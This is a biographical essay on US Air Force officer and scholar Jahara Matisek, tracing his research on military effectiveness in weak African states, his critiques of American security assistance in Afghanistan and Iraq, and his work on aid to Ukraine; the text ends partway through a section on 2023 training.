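# Jahara "Franky" Matisek: Air Force pilot, military scholar and writer on Ukraine and drone warfare

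## From Air Force pilot to doctor of political science, 2005 to 2018

Jahara "Franky" Matisek is a lieutenant colonel and pilot in the US Air Force who also holds a doctorate in political science. He writes about how armies work and why some fail. According to the U.S. Naval War College's faculty profile, *Jahara Matisek, Ph.D*, in 2025 he became Command Center Director in the Joint Operations Center of US Northern Command (NORTHCOM), the command responsible for defending the American homeland. The Payne Institute for Public Policy, a research centre where he is a fellow, lists the same post in its profile, *Jahara “Franky” Matisek (PhD)*, and credits him with two books and more than 130 articles.

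Much of that writing concerns security assistance, which is the weapons, money, training and advice that one state gives to another state's armed forces. Security force assistance (SFA) is the part that trains, advises and equips foreign forces so that they can provide security themselves, as when American sergeants spend six months teaching a foreign battalion to patrol without them. In his doctoral dissertation, *Pathways to Military Effectiveness*, Matisek (2018) put American security aid to African states between 2000 and 2016 at $31 billion, of which Egypt received $22 billion.

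### Ten years of flying

Matisek graduated from the US Air Force Academy in 2005 with a degree in behavioural science. He flew the C-17, a large jet transport, and became an instructor aircraft commander, according to a Small Wars Journal author note from his time as a captain. In 2011 he began four years of teaching basic flying in the T-6, a propeller-driven trainer, at the Euro-NATO Joint Jet Pilot Training programme in Wichita Falls, Texas. Dutch and German pilots there gave him the call sign "Frankenstein", which soon became "Franky". He earned master's degrees in public administration (2010) and international relations (2012).

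He later described this period as a decade "as a cargo pilot", which leaves out the years of teaching. The U.S. Naval War College says he has flown over 3,700 hours, including time in two aircraft he flew only after 2015.

### The fellowship and the change of subject

In 2015 the Air Force sent Matisek to Northwestern University, outside Chicago. According to *Not your grandfather’s militaries*, a Northwestern news article from late in his doctoral studies, the Air Force pays for an officer to live and study as a civilian for three years. The officer then takes that experience back into military education as a professor, strategist or senior leader. The Air Force Academy's Department of Military and Strategic Studies sponsored Matisek's degree and expected him back as an associate professor. Other bodies, including the Social Science Research Council and Northwestern's own institutes, paid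 for research trips.

He arrived wanting to study how American airpower changes the way government forces and rebels organise themselves, with Libya, Afghanistan, Iraq, Somalia and the Balkans as cases. His publications from those years, as listed by the U.S. Naval War College, include early pieces on drones and a rebuttal of General David Petraeus on airpower in Afghanistan. His adviser William Reno, a political scientist who directed Northwestern's Program of African Studies, liked the idea but expected serious fieldwork. The Air Force would not let a serving officer interview people in war zones or failed states.

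While looking for countries that his superiors would accept for his research, Matisek read the literature that classes states as strong or weak. It did not fit what he knew about armies, because some states that political scientists called weak seemed to have rather good ones, and this became his new subject.

Reno, who supervised Matisek, also became his co-author. In January 2018 Reno gave a lunchtime lecture on their joint work, in which they argued that a professional army in Africa need not look like the US Army, which stays out of politics and concentrates on technical skill. According to Northwestern University, they compared armies by whether their institutions had conservative or revolutionary origins and whether the ruling coalition was open or closed. Their first joint article, on how insurgents recruit, appeared in the journal *Civil Wars* the same year.

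### Why would a weak state build a strong army?

A weak state is one whose civilian institutions have little capacity to tax, administer and enforce rules. One would expect its army to be weak too, because a government that cannot run schools will struggle to provide soldiers with pay, fuel and spare parts.

Even a ruler who could build a good army has cause not to. The political scientist Peter Feaver stated the general problem: civilians want an army strong enough to do anything they ask and obedient enough to do only what they authorise. In a weak state little stands between a capable officer corps and the presidential palace. After stripping out rumoured and merely plotted coups from a standard dataset, Matisek counted 162 military coups and coup attempts in Africa since 1946, of which 77 succeeded. (Elsewhere in the dissertation he gives 90 successes.)

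African rulers also need armies less than European rulers once did. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European states grew strong because they had to raise men and money to fight one another. In Africa, the UN Charter of 1945 and the Organisation of African Unity's charter of 1963 discouraged conquest, and Matisek lists only 22 episodes of conventional war between African states from 1946 to 2016. A government in trouble can often count on peacekeepers, a former colonial power or a foreign donor. Rulers therefore tend to see an effective army as dangerous and unnecessary, though a few poor countries built one.

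Military effectiveness is how well an army turns its people and equipment into the results its government wants. Matisek starts from the definition of the historians Allan Millett, Williamson Murray and Kenneth Watman, for whom a fully effective army draws "maximum combat power from the resources physically and politically available". He objects that this definition suits the industrial armies of the world wars. African armies fight insurgents and join peacekeeping missions but seldom fight other national armies, and their governments are keen to prevent them from staging coups. He therefore looks for armies that adapt, that train and promote on merit, and that can send troops abroad and keep them there.

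Matisek's definition of effectiveness includes, from the rulers' point of view, a disciplined force's ability to repress specific opponents of the regime instead of attacking whole communities. An army can therefore be effective by this measure and still be a danger to citizens.

### Four cases and a yardstick

Four countries fitted the puzzle. Senegal has kept essentially the same political order since independence from France in 1960. In the other three, rebels fought their way to the capital and turned their own fighters into the national army: Yoweri Museveni's movement in Uganda in 1986, the coalition under Meles Zenawi in Ethiopia in 1991, and Paul Kagame's front in Rwanda in 1994. According to Matisek, none of the four had faced a significant military coup attempt since those dates.

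All four had incomes per head well below the sub-Saharan average. Yet between 2000 and 2016 Rwanda ranked first in Africa, and Senegal third, for UN peacekeepers relative to population. Uganda and Ethiopia sent more soldiers abroad outside UN missions than any other African country, according to a dataset of 299 deployments that Matisek compiled.

Deployment is a rough measure, though, because it shows that an army can move and supply troops but not that the troops fight well. Governments also earn money from peacekeeping. Matisek acknowledges this but doubts that money explains why these four put resources into their armies before sending them anywhere. Some of his own figures complicate his argument, because they suggest that an army can deploy well and still disobey its government. Niger's army, about the size of Botswana's, contributed 132,513 troops to UN missions between 1994 and 2017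 by his count, while Botswana contributed 19,178 between 1993 and 2009. Niger's officers staged coups in 1999 and 2010, and Botswana's never have.

He also concedes that he chose countries because they had the outcome he wanted to explain, which makes it hard to tell causes from coincidences. To address this, he compares each one with neighbours that failed, such as Burundi for Rwanda and Eritrea for Ethiopia.

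### How a military enclave forms

Matisek proposes the "military enclave" as the answer, an army that runs on rules and merit inside a state that runs on patronage. Rulers of such states usually protect themselves by giving posts to kin and clients, moving able officials around before they build a following, and setting one security service against another. These practices ruin the institutions and work against a military enclave.

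Sometimes, however, a ruler benefits more from a competent institution than from a docile one. Angola's state oil company, Sonangol, kept skilled managers and Western help amid general corruption because its profits paid for the regime's hold on power. On a smaller scale, if a ruler gives aircraft maintenance to a loyal but unqualified client, an aircraft will eventually crash.

For a whole army to have that protection, politicians and officers must strike a bargain. Matisek thinks the opportunity comes when leaders found or refound a state, at independence or after a rebel victory. Politicians let officers promote, train and deploy troops without constant meddling, and officers don't overthrow the government. Both sides then have reasons to keep the bargain. The ruler has troops who can put down rebellions and win standing abroad. The officers have careers to protect, and since a purge could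 hit all of them, they discourage colleagues from anything that looks like plotting. The army also takes on a role in the country's development, as well as its defence, by building roads, managing state firms and keeping the peace abroad.

Dozens of African officers told Matisek that they used WhatsApp during combat operations because formal channels were too slow. Such informal habits make up for weak official procedures. Using WhatsApp worked, although Western trainers would probably not teach it.

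In Matisek's account, foreign training can help an enclave develop but cannot create one, because the local ruler decides whether to tolerate a competent army. This explains why he thought $103 billion of American security assistance to Iraq and Afghanistan had bought so little.

Matisek's theory also adds a third type of army to the standard Western division between political armies and apolitical ones, which are considered better. He argues that this third type, the personalist army, bound by loyalty to a leader or commander, can fight well. In a five-day border war in 1985, Mali's personalist army drove back the forces of Burkina Faso, even though Burkina Faso had a revolutionary ideology and a slightly richer economy. Burkina Faso suffered almost 400 casualties and Mali fewer than 100.

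### Senegal as the worked example

Senegal's army kept its French structures at independence, along with a doctrine called the *Armée-Nation*, or "army-nation", under which soldiers earn public goodwill through development projects and peacekeeping. Peacekeeping also drives promotion. One Senegalese general told Matisek in August 2017 that promotions in Senegal "are like the stairs", while in many other African armies they are like an elevator. This matters for coups because officers who are promoted gradually owe their rank to the institution rather than to a patron who lifted them to the top.

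By 2018 Senegal had had four presidents, with peaceful handovers between them. It came closest to a rupture in December 1962, when President Léopold Sédar Senghor's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, was accused of plotting a parliamentary coup and went to prison. The chief of defence, General Amadou Fall, had to resign because he had supported Dia, and a more loyal general replaced him. So even this model apolitical army changed commanders for political reasons in its first years, which fits the idea of a bargain better than the idea that the army was above politics from the start.

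Matisek compares Senegal with West African neighbours that had similar patronage politics but suffered coups, and concludes that Senegal avoided them because of the choices its presidents and officers made. He also credits the colonial inheritance, a cohesive society and "luck" in the early years, and doubts that other countries could repeat the result. If luck and cohesion mattered most, leaders elsewhere can learn much less from Senegal's choices.

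The model of rebel-built armies is easier to apply elsewhere, but less well established. Matisek expected Abiy Ahmed, who became Ethiopia's prime minister in 2018, to continue the rule of the former guerrillas. In November 2020 Abiy's government went to war with the Tigrayan party that had led the guerrillas.

### Firepower and public services in 54 countries

In the fourth chapter, Matisek tested whether African states' armies and civil administrations differ in strength. He plotted all 54 states on two scales. For military power he used the 2015 Global Firepower Index, a non-academic ranking that combines over 50 variables and gives most weight to weapons, personnel and budgets. For state capacity he used the public-services score from the Fragile States Index, which covers areas such as policing, schooling, water, health care and roads. He rescaled both from 0 for the weakest African state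 to 1 for the strongest and divided the plot into quadrants.

Algeria, Egypt, Morocco, Tunisia and South Africa scored high on both scales. Botswana and a few small island states had good services and little firepower. Matisek's argument is about the quadrant of states with poor services and strong armies, which he numbers III in one passage and IV in others. His main result is that firepower generally rises with a country's material resources, but in some sub-Saharan states it is far more developed than anything else the government provides.

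The data behind this are thin. The firepower index covered only 30 of the 54 countries, and Matisek used statistical software to estimate scores for the other 24. The index also counts population, labour force and oil production, which raise a big country's score regardless of its army. He had Africa policy staff at the Pentagon check the ranking, which helps somewhat. The clearest example of the problem is Libya, which had rival parliaments and several armed factions after 2011 but was still classed among the weak states with strong armies. Matisek accepts that firepower is not the same as effectiveness. The chapter can therefore show that a mismatch exists, but not which armies are effective.

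He also ran correlations for 43 sub-Saharan countries and found that those receiving more American SFA money were more corrupt. He takes this as evidence that the aid props up corrupt governments, but the correlation could also arise because Washington spends most in troubled places, which tend to be corrupt already.

### Five kinds of army

Matisek judges an army's effectiveness by its firepower and by how well it organises itself to generate strength without threatening the country's political leaders. Combining the two dimensions gives five types.

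| Type | Firepower | Organisation | Relations with the government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ineffective | Low | Weak | Mutual suspicion; each side pursues its own gain |
| Resourceful | Low | Strong | Leaders trust the army and give it autonomy |
| Hollow | High | Weak | Leaders over-control the army and buy loyalty |
| Effective | High | Strong | The army is capable and poses no threat |
| Parochial | In between | Mixed | Some competence, but coups remain a worry |

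Somalia is his example of an ineffective army. It had about 22,000 soldiers on the payroll but closer to 10,000 in reality, because commanders pocketed the pay of men who did not exist. Its one competent unit, the 500-strong Danab, lived in an American-run compound and regularly got into firefights with other Somali forces. Botswana's army is resourceful. The country had no army until 1977, then spent generously on officer education, and now uses its soldiers mostly against poachers. Nigeria has Africa's largest population and economy and plenty of advanced weapons, but its government does not trust the army, which has struggled against the jihadist group Boko Haram. Matisek calls this a hollow or "Fabergé egg" army, costly and easily broken. Chad's army is parochial, which places it in the middle. Its troops have a reputation for courage, and the country's president had faced at least eight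 military coup attempts since 1990.

In this model, an army moves up or down when its organisation changes. Better organisation can turn an ineffective army into a resourceful one, or a hollow army into an effective one, but new weapons cannot do either. Foreign security force assistance can move an army up only where local politics allow it and the donor and recipient want the same thing.

The second dimension is flawed because it puts competence and harmlessness on a single scale. An army that fights well but also seizes power fits only in the catch-all middle. And if only armies that are safe for their governments count as effective, then the finding that effective armies have good relations with their governments is partly true by definition.

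### Interviews by a serving officer

Matisek relied on interviews to explain why politicians trust an army, a question that cannot be answered with numbers. He conducted more than 80 with officials at the Pentagon and at US Africa Command in Germany, and in the summer of 2017 he spoke to officers in the four case countries. He found people by snowball sampling, in which each interviewee introduces the researcher to others. Northwestern's ethics board approved the study. He kept his sources anonymous and left out many dates and positions, because so few people knew some of the facts that printing them would have identified the source.

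Being a military officer helped Matisek talk to African officers. Reno told Northwestern University that they might wonder what to make of a civilian professor in his fifties, whereas a major in the US Air Force could draw on shared experience. Matisek knew the jargon, joked about America's habit of throwing money at its enemies, and held many of the conversations informally, sometimes over beer or wine. But the United States also trains and equips African armies, which gives African officers some reason to impress an American one.

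Someone at a Social Science Research Council workshop told Matisek that the Senegalese officials "were just telling you what you wanted to hear". He replied that he had cross-checked his interviews and that the people he met clearly believed what they said. One colonel had wept while describing how his troops fought off an ambush in South Sudan.

The reply answers a charge of lying but not one of bias, since a proud officer can be sincere and wrong about his own army. Snowball sampling makes this worse, because officers tend to introduce colleagues they trust, who are unlikely to include a purged rival or a victim of repression. Because the interviewees are anonymous, other scholars cannot go back to them. The Air Force's travel limits probably narrowed the research too, by steering it towards stable countries that would welcome an American officer. Although the records of coups and deployments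 do not depend on the interviews, the claims about promotion on merit and trust between officers and politicians rely heavily on them.

Matisek had expected more interest from the Department of Defense. The Pentagon's public affairs office reviewed the dissertation before publication and, he wrote, changed nothing. Nobody in the Department of Defense asked him about his findings. The only questions came from the Air Force Academy department that had sponsored him, which asked whether he would finish in time to teach.

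## Teaching, Kandahar and the case against American-built armies, 2018 to 2022

In 2018 Matisek returned to the Air Force Academy in Colorado, whose Department of Military and Strategic Studies had sponsored his doctorate. According to the U.S. Naval War College, he taught cadets military strategy and the fundamentals of joint war-fighting, in which the armed services operate together. He also taught flying in the T-53, a light propeller aircraft. The college lists him as an associate professor from 2018, but he seems to have gained that title later. *Getting American Security Force Assistance Right* (Matisek and Reno, 2019) listed him in January 2019 as a major and assistant professor. In October 2020 he was a lieutenant colonel and still an assistant professor, and a year later he signed himself as an associate professor.

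Four of Matisek's cadets became his co-authors, on subjects ranging from new ammunition to veganism as a national security question. *Limited Wars in the Periphery* (Matisek and Williamson 2020), written with one of them, argued that the United States should keep its military assistance missions in Africa and the Middle East properly resourced while it prepared to face China and Russia, because those two countries would otherwise fill the gap. In 2022 Matisek, his Academy colleague Ryan Burke and Mike Fowler edited the second edition of *Military Strategy, Joint Operations, and Airpower*. He had written the first edition's chapter on combining air, space and cyber forces.

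### The Minerva project and the fellowships

In 2019 the Department of Defense paid Matisek to continue his dissertation research, although nobody there had asked him about the dissertation. The money came from Minerva, the department's programme for university social science on security questions. One branch of Minerva pairs civilian researchers with teachers at military colleges, according to the call for proposals (Department of Defense, 2019). The department awarded that year's teams $2 million in total and said the research should also inform its policymakers and help train future officers.

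Matisek and Burke worked with Reno on a project called "Foreign Military Training: Building Effective Armed Forces in Weak States". Reno was the principal investigator, according to Notre Dame International Security Center's *The Principal/Agent Problem With Military Assistance to Ukraine* (2023). Matisek's research on American military aid was funded by a department that provides much of it. The funding does not seem to have softened his conclusions. He said of $340 billion in aid since 2000 that "a lot of this was a waste", in a podcast quoted in Army Times' *The US track record at building foreign militaries isn't great* (2022).

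By 2018 he was also a non-resident fellow of the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point that publishes on current conflicts. By October 2021 he was fellows director of the Irregular Warfare Initiative, whose members describe themselves in *Five Years After the Withdrawal* as volunteers trying to bridge the gap between scholars and practitioners. At the Air Force Academy, he was a senior fellow of the Homeland Defense Institute, which studies the defence of American territory, and director of research at the Center for Air Power Studies.

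### Kandahar, 2020

In 2020 the Air Force sent Matisek to Afghanistan as an instructor pilot on the E-11, a converted business jet that relays communications between aircraft and ground forces when their radios cannot reach one another directly, as often happens in mountainous country. The U.S. Naval War College credits him with 60 combat missions there. He was also director of operations and then commander of the 451st Expeditionary Operations Support Squadron, a job the college describes as directing and commanding air operations at Kandahar Airfield. He received the Bronze Star for leading the squadron, according to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Jahara Matisek*.

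That February the United States had agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its troops by May 2021. Several details in Matisek's later account of the Afghan army date from the year of his tour. For example, any fuel that passed through an Afghan middleman had to be tested for purity before it was safe to put in a vehicle or aircraft.

### How aid produces a Fabergé egg army

Matisek had used the term "Fabergé egg" in his dissertation for one type of African army, but in his articles from 2018 onwards he used it to criticise donors.

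In *The crisis of American military assistance*, Matisek (2018) wrote that American aid helped the governments of Greece, Turkey, South Korea and Taiwan resist communist takeovers during the Cold War. He argued that aid worked where Washington committed heavily at the start and the recipient was able and willing to use it. South Vietnam's leaders put their own political survival first, and Washington fell into what he called "strategic dithering". Officials knew what winning would take but doubted that voters would support it, so they settled for a policy of not losing. After 2001, he wrote, politicians repeated the mistake by treating soldiers as a better investment than diplomats. He wanted long commitments, more money for the State Department and a single "czar" in charge of military assistance.

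The four Cold War successes had both generous aid and fairly capable governments, so they cannot show which mattered more. If the governments mattered more, larger commitments to weak states would mostly still fail, at greater expense.

In their 2019 *Joint Force Quarterly* article, Matisek and Reno argue that the government of a weak state rules through bargains with strongmen, militias and clans because it provides too few services to win loyalty otherwise. American trainers bring weapons, money and courses, but they have to work through officials who are party to those bargains. The officials give the aid to loyal followers or use it against rivals. The army then looks stronger, but its units still answer to factions, and it falls apart once the Americans leave.

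Matisek and Reno describe three traps, each with a country to illustrate it:

- **Unaffordable.** American inspectors estimated in 2014 that Afghanistan would need over 370,000 security personnel, at more than $5 billion a year. That would have consumed most of the government's budget. Foreign donors paid instead, which left Afghan leaders with little reason to reform.
- **Threatening.** Somali politicians feared parts of their own army and armed favoured groups against them. Turkey, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates made this worse by pursuing interests of their own in the army.
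- **Politicised.** Iraq's prime minister, Nuri al-Maliki, filled the army with loyalists and favoured Shia over Sunni Muslims. Many units fled from small groups of Islamic State fighters. One American adviser found in 2015 that commanders were dismissing wounded soldiers to avoid paying their medical bills.

Even good training can backfire. Lamin Sanneh, a Gambian officer, earned a master's degree at the National Defense University in Washington, went home to serve a corrupt president, and attempted a coup. He had learned the professional standards his teachers intended, but his government didn't meet them.

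Programmes tend to miss all this because of how they measure success. In a May 2020 essay for War on the Rocks, Matisek and the researcher Emily Knowles complained that "success" had come to mean attendance at basic training, the ability to patrol and accurate shooting. In the US Army's *Military Review*, Matisek and Commons (2021) added that many advisers wrongly expect a foreign unit to adapt to Western institutions.

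Each of the three countries did have one good unit: the Afghan commandos, Somalia's Danab and Iraq's "Golden Division". Matisek and Reno argue that these units were good because they were kept apart from the politics around them, as what Matisek's dissertation called military enclaves. Danab, however, depended on American trainers for that separation. The two concede that an insulated militia for counterterrorism is the best the US military can build at present. To do better, it would have to back reform-minded leaders for years, accept armies that take part in running the state, as in Rwanda, and reward advisers, whose careers often suffer from such postings. Matisek and Reno doubt that the American public would support so much involvement, which is a serious weakness in their proposal.

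### Competing with China and Russia in Africa

In October 2020, Matisek extended the argument to the Sahel in *International Competition to Provide Security Force Assistance in Africa*, published in the journal *PRISM*. Burkina Faso, Chad, Mali, Mauritania and Niger had formed a joint counterterrorism force with a planned strength of 10,000. An officer at US Africa Command had called it a "pipedream" in 2017 because these armies could barely function at home. Matisek's own objection is that governments that label every opponent a terrorist stop asking what those opponents want, which may be autonomy or a share of patronage.

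The United States also competes with rival arms suppliers. An Ethiopian general told Matisek that he had waited about two years for American mortars to use against jihadists in Somalia. Meanwhile, he bought weapons from China and Russia, which arrived within weeks. Matisek puts much of the blame for such delays on the Leahy rules, under which American officials vet foreign units for gross human rights abuses. He supports the rules' purpose but wants faster procedures. His own example of Cameroon suggests why vetting takes time. An elite battalion trained by France, Israel and the United States fought insurgents well there but also attacked English-speaking villages.

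He recommends making aid conditional on political reform, tying it to development, and paying trusted African armies to train their neighbours. He suggests Senegal for the Sahel, and Ethiopia and Rwanda for central and eastern Africa.

The first recommendation is difficult to reconcile with his view that Washington can hardly punish a partner by cancelling aid when China and Russia will step in. Conditions on aid have little force if the donor cannot risk withdrawing it. Ethiopia also proved a poor choice, because its government went to war with the Tigrayan party the following month. Senegal is the stronger candidate because it has a long record of civilian rule and is close to the Sahel in language and politics.

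### The Afghan collapse as a test

The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021. Matisek and Reno had written two years earlier that Afghan units could fight beside Western troops but collapsed without them, so the army's collapse seemed to strongly support their argument. In October Matisek gave his explanation in *Requiem for the Afghan “Fabergé Egg” Army* (2021), drawing on interviews with more than fifty military advisers since 2017 and conversations with Afghan troops and foreign contractors.

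Jobs and promotions in the Afghan forces generally went to people with money or connections. As late as 2020 there were no annual assessments, so good officers had no performance record to support a promotion. The government feared that soldiers would join local warlords, so it posted most of them far from home, and many deserted to get back to their families. The Taliban offered to pay one maintenance sergeant twice his army salary and spare his family if he looked after their vehicles.

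American decisions made the problems worse. Congress planned to supply 159 Black Hawk helicopters, although Afghan crews preferred the Russian-designed Mi-17. Foreign contractors did most of the aircraft maintenance, and those Matisek interviewed refused to work at Afghan bases without uniformed NATO troops to protect them. When the troops withdrew, the contractors left too.

Good outside evidence supports this part of the argument. According to Air University's *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force*, the United States had tried to build forces that mirrored its own and relied on air power, without an air force that could maintain itself. After contractors left in May and June 2021, any aircraft that needed repair stayed on the ground. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the American watchdog for the war's spending, found in 2022 that no single country or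 agency had been responsible for developing the Afghan forces, and that staff rotated constantly. These findings fit Matisek's complaint about dithering and his earlier call for one person in charge.

Other evidence fits Matisek's account less well. He wrote that the Afghan forces mostly avoided major battles and negotiated their surrenders. *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces*, published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, concludes that they fought fiercely in many areas and that their failure had many causes, including Afghan politicians, commanders and an effective Taliban strategy. The unaffordability trap also did not work as he and Reno had described. The forces lost air support, repairs and confidence before they lost their funding. In July 2021 the United States and NATO were still promising $4 billion a year, about twice the Afghan government's revenue.

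Leaders' decisions at the end also mattered. A former Afghan officer recalls in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Afghan Army* that President Ashraf Ghani fled without telling his military commanders. Even an army with better promotion rules might have given up then.

Matisek cited the Afghan collapse to challenge other scholars' research, with mixed success. Some had argued that a larger training presence makes partner forces more effective, and he replied that two decades of massive presence had not made Afghans willing to fight. But in 2019 he and Reno had summarised that research as finding that success requires closely aligned interests as well as a large commitment, and in Afghanistan the interests diverged. He also questioned research linking ethnic inequality to desertion, because the Afghan army was more diverse than the Taliban. That comparison is weak evidence, since a diverse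 army can still treat its ethnic groups unequally.

He proposed a new US command for security assistance, an adviser career that could lead to the highest ranks, and long missions with little staff turnover. These reforms would all change how Americans organise themselves, although much of his diagnosis concerns how Afghans governed.

### A rival explanation: advisers who would not bargain

*All Rapport, No Results* (Tecott 2021) addressed that gap eleven days after Kabul fell. Rachel Tecott, a political scientist then at the Naval War College who now publishes as Rachel Metz, agrees with Matisek that the leaders of recipient countries often do not want a better army. *Building Security Forces & Stabilizing Nations* (Biddle 2017) had already described how Washington's interests diverge from those of its usual partners. Metz asks why the Americans did so little to change their partners' minds.

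In *The Cult of the Persuasive* (2023), Metz draws on oral histories, declassified documents and over a hundred interviews to describe four ways advisers can influence a partner: teaching, persuading, making aid conditional or taking direct command. In Iraq, advisers almost always stopped at persuasion, even while their counterparts ignored them. She traces this to the US Army's desire to protect its main mission of combat, keep its bureaucracy running smoothly and keep civilians out of its affairs. Bargaining over aid threatens all three, so the Army teaches advisers that friendship works and pressure backfires.

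Metz's best evidence concerns General David Petraeus. He threatened to cut assistance to Iraq's Counter Terrorism Service to stop an interim prime minister from taking personal control of it. Later, he and two colleagues withheld logistical support from police units until al-Maliki replaced their sectarian commanders. Both efforts worked, but his successors went back to persuasion. Other scholars say Petraeus could apply pressure only because the 2007 troop surge gave him better information and more leverage. Metz answers that he had applied pressure before the surge, when his superior had at least as much information and leverage but did not use them.

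Matisek and Metz differ most over how far better American methods could overcome bad local politics. Both count South Korea as a success. Matisek credits a large commitment and a capable recipient, while Metz stresses that American officers controlled appointments and supplies and dissolved a Korean corps that had performed miserably. South Korea was also fighting off an invasion, which gave its leaders a strong reason to want a working army whatever the advisers did. Matisek attributes the quality of the Afghan commandos to their isolation from Afghan politics, and Metz attributes it to advisers who used incentives and command as well as teaching. The commandos had both, so it is equally hard to tell which one explains their quality.

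Metz explains American behaviour better, because she can account for why advisers in the same country acted differently. She agrees with much of what Matisek says about the results. Even with incentives and direct command, she writes, the Iraqi and Afghan armies would probably have fallen far short of American aims. She would end military assistance to most states and keep it for those with strong institutions and willing leaders, with a possible exception for small elite units. Her proposal fits Matisek's diagnosis better than his own call for longer missions does.

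Metz quotes his phrase on the second page of her article, and the Center for Army Lessons Learned (2022), a US Army body that circulates experience from the field, reprinted an essay he and Reno had written after the collapse. The wider argument remains open. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, returned to it in July 2026 with *Does the Security Assistance the U.S. Provides Really Work?* (2026), which calls scepticism about such aid understandable after Iraq and Afghanistan.

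### Old and New Battlespaces

Since 2018 Matisek had also been writing with Buddhika Jayamaha about social media as a place where states fight and about attacks on civil society as a form of war. This work led to his other book of 2022, *Old and New Battlespaces: Society, Military Power, and War*, which they published in March. The Irregular Warfare Initiative summarises the book's theme as everything becoming a weapon, and everyone a combatant, in the information age.

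The idea helps describe a campaign of false stories, which can damage a country without any soldier crossing its border. Taken literally, it goes too far, because the laws of war protect civilians as people who are not combatants, and someone who passes on a false story does not become a lawful target. That April, Matisek applied the idea to the United States in an essay for the US Army War College, "The New Battlespace is Here: The American Homeland is No Longer Safe".

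## The Naval War College and the study of aid to Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Matisek left the Air Force Academy for the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, where he became a military professor in the National Security Affairs Department. Military professors are serving officers who teach alongside civilian academics. The department teaches how governments make security policy, mostly to mid-career and senior officers. According to the college, Matisek won its military faculty awards for research in 2024 and for service in 2025.

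He began two research projects in 2024, both with university partners. In the first, he, Reno and Burke compare official and unofficial military aid and study how to improve Western training programmes. The Defense Security Cooperation University, the Pentagon's school for people who manage military aid, funds the project. In the second, a Minerva project, he and Catherine Luther of the University of Tennessee look for patterns in Russian influence operations, which are attempts to sway politics and opinion in other countries. In 2022, he and Olga Chiriac had written about Russian campaigns in Eastern Europe.

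Most of his writing on Ukraine came out of the older Minerva project on armies in weak states. The articles list the grant number that Lawfare's author page gives for that project. The team was interviewing people in Kyiv by August 2021, six months before Russia's full-scale invasion.

### Why aid seemed to work in Ukraine

On 8 February 2023 Matisek, Reno and Sam Rosenberg, an Army officer and doctoral student, published *US-led Security Assistance to Ukraine is Working* with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. They had interviewed dozens of American, NATO and Ukrainian military personnel over the previous year and visited a US Army training base in Germany.

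They described how Ukrainians and their foreign partners solved problems as they arose. A Ukrainian civilian had written a smartphone app that calculated how to aim artillery. The American National Guard unit running the training gave interpreters separate classes on the weapons, because many of the technical terms had no Ukrainian equivalent. Technicians in Eastern Europe took repair calls from the battlefield. But one Ukrainian soldier's unit could not find manuals for its Spanish weapons, and the camp was half empty in December while the US government decided whether to train whole units.

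The three authors defended Washington's slow release of heavier weapons as "smart incrementalism", arguing that each step let the allies test equipment and gauge Russia's reaction before the next.

These interviews are good evidence that Ukrainians used the aid, but they cannot show how much of Ukraine's success it caused. Matisek and his co-authors attribute that success to ingenuity, motivation and morale.

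A week later, in *More Bang for the SFA Buck*, published by the Modern War Institute, the same three explained why Ukraine had escaped the Fabergé egg problem. American security aid had jumped from $2.8 billion between 2014 and early 2022 to more than $20 billion in 2022 alone. Similar surges in Iraq and Afghanistan had produced hollow armies. They argued that Ukraine's soldiers wanted to fight and that its government had the political will the Afghan government had lacked. American trainers also had old contacts, because the California National Guard had worked with Ukraine's military since 1993. Land borders with NATO countries made deliveries easy, an advantage that Taiwan would not have.

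Their third article that month, RUSI's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2023), added reforms to the list. After Russia's first invasion in 2014, Ukraine had started to build a corps of sergeants, created special operations forces and set up a system for quickly enlisting civilians in territorial defence. In August 2021, several Ukrainian officers still complained to the team about corruption, incompetence and alcoholism in their army. When the team went back to them in early 2023, the officers said these problems had mostly gone because the war had forced people to act responsibly.

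Outside accounts agree that Ukraine's own efforts mattered most, but differ over when those efforts took hold. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs credits Ukraine's work before 2022 on its shortages of men, equipment and training, and the combat experience it gained in those years. *The Surprising Success of U.S. Military Aid to Ukraine* dates the change to February 2022, before which Ukrainian officials accepted American advice but avoided reforms that threatened powerful interests. If the later date is right, the invasion gave Ukraine's leaders the same motive to reform that South Korea's leaders had in 1950. Donors can't create that motive elsewhere, so they can learn little from Ukraine's success about how to help a government that fears its own officers most.

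### Volunteers, charities and private messages

In April 2023 the three turned to informal security assistance, meaning help to a country at war from volunteers, charities and private firms, outside government programmes. Matisek, Reno and Rosenberg (2023), in *More than a Hobby*, found three sources of it:

- **Ukrainian civil society.** Groups such as Come Back Alive had supplied night-vision goggles, drones and medical kit since 2014. Several soldiers told the team that it was common for a unit to get all its drones from such groups.
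- **Personal contacts between soldiers.** Weapons often arrived without instructions. Western officers taught Ukrainian units to use them over video calls, and NATO personnel privately passed on firing tables, which show gunners how to aim for a given range.
- **Foreign volunteers.** Some fought, but others trained soldiers or raised money. Blue/Yellow, a Lithuanian and American charity, delivered supplies straight to units at the front.

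Three of the larger charities, Blue/Yellow, Razom and the Prytula Foundation, had together raised or delivered about $163 million, a small sum compared with the more than $113 billion in official aid of all kinds. But Matisek and his co-authors argued that volunteers supplied what governments could not supply quickly. That is plausible for drones and first-aid kits, but much of the evidence came from the charities' own leaders. One of those leaders, David Plaster, who ran a training organisation, co-wrote an article with Matisek and Reno less than a year later.

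They also reported that some volunteers taught under false credentials and that one group, Ripley's Heroes, was under federal investigation over alleged breaches of export law. Several Ukrainian officers said that public campaigns to buy large Turkish drones drew money away from artillery shells.

Matisek and colleagues wanted the US government to waive some export licences, which could cost volunteers up to $2,500 each, and to release weapon manuals marked as unfit for export. They proposed that military planners give charities space on cargo aircraft and that the White House consider compelling SpaceX to provide its Starlink internet service. They also asked governments to vet volunteer groups, which would catch frauds but bring in some of the paperwork that volunteers were valued for avoiding.

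### From praise to "Ukrainify"

Matisek and Alexandra Chinchilla, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, made the case for European trainers in *Foreign Affairs* in May 2023. According to a summary by the Royal Australian Air Force, they reported that Britain trained about 10,000 Ukrainians in 2022 and the United States about 3,100, while Europe was supplying about half of the advanced training that larger formations needed for manoeuvre warfare. They wrote that Ukraine's coming offensive would depend heavily on such training.

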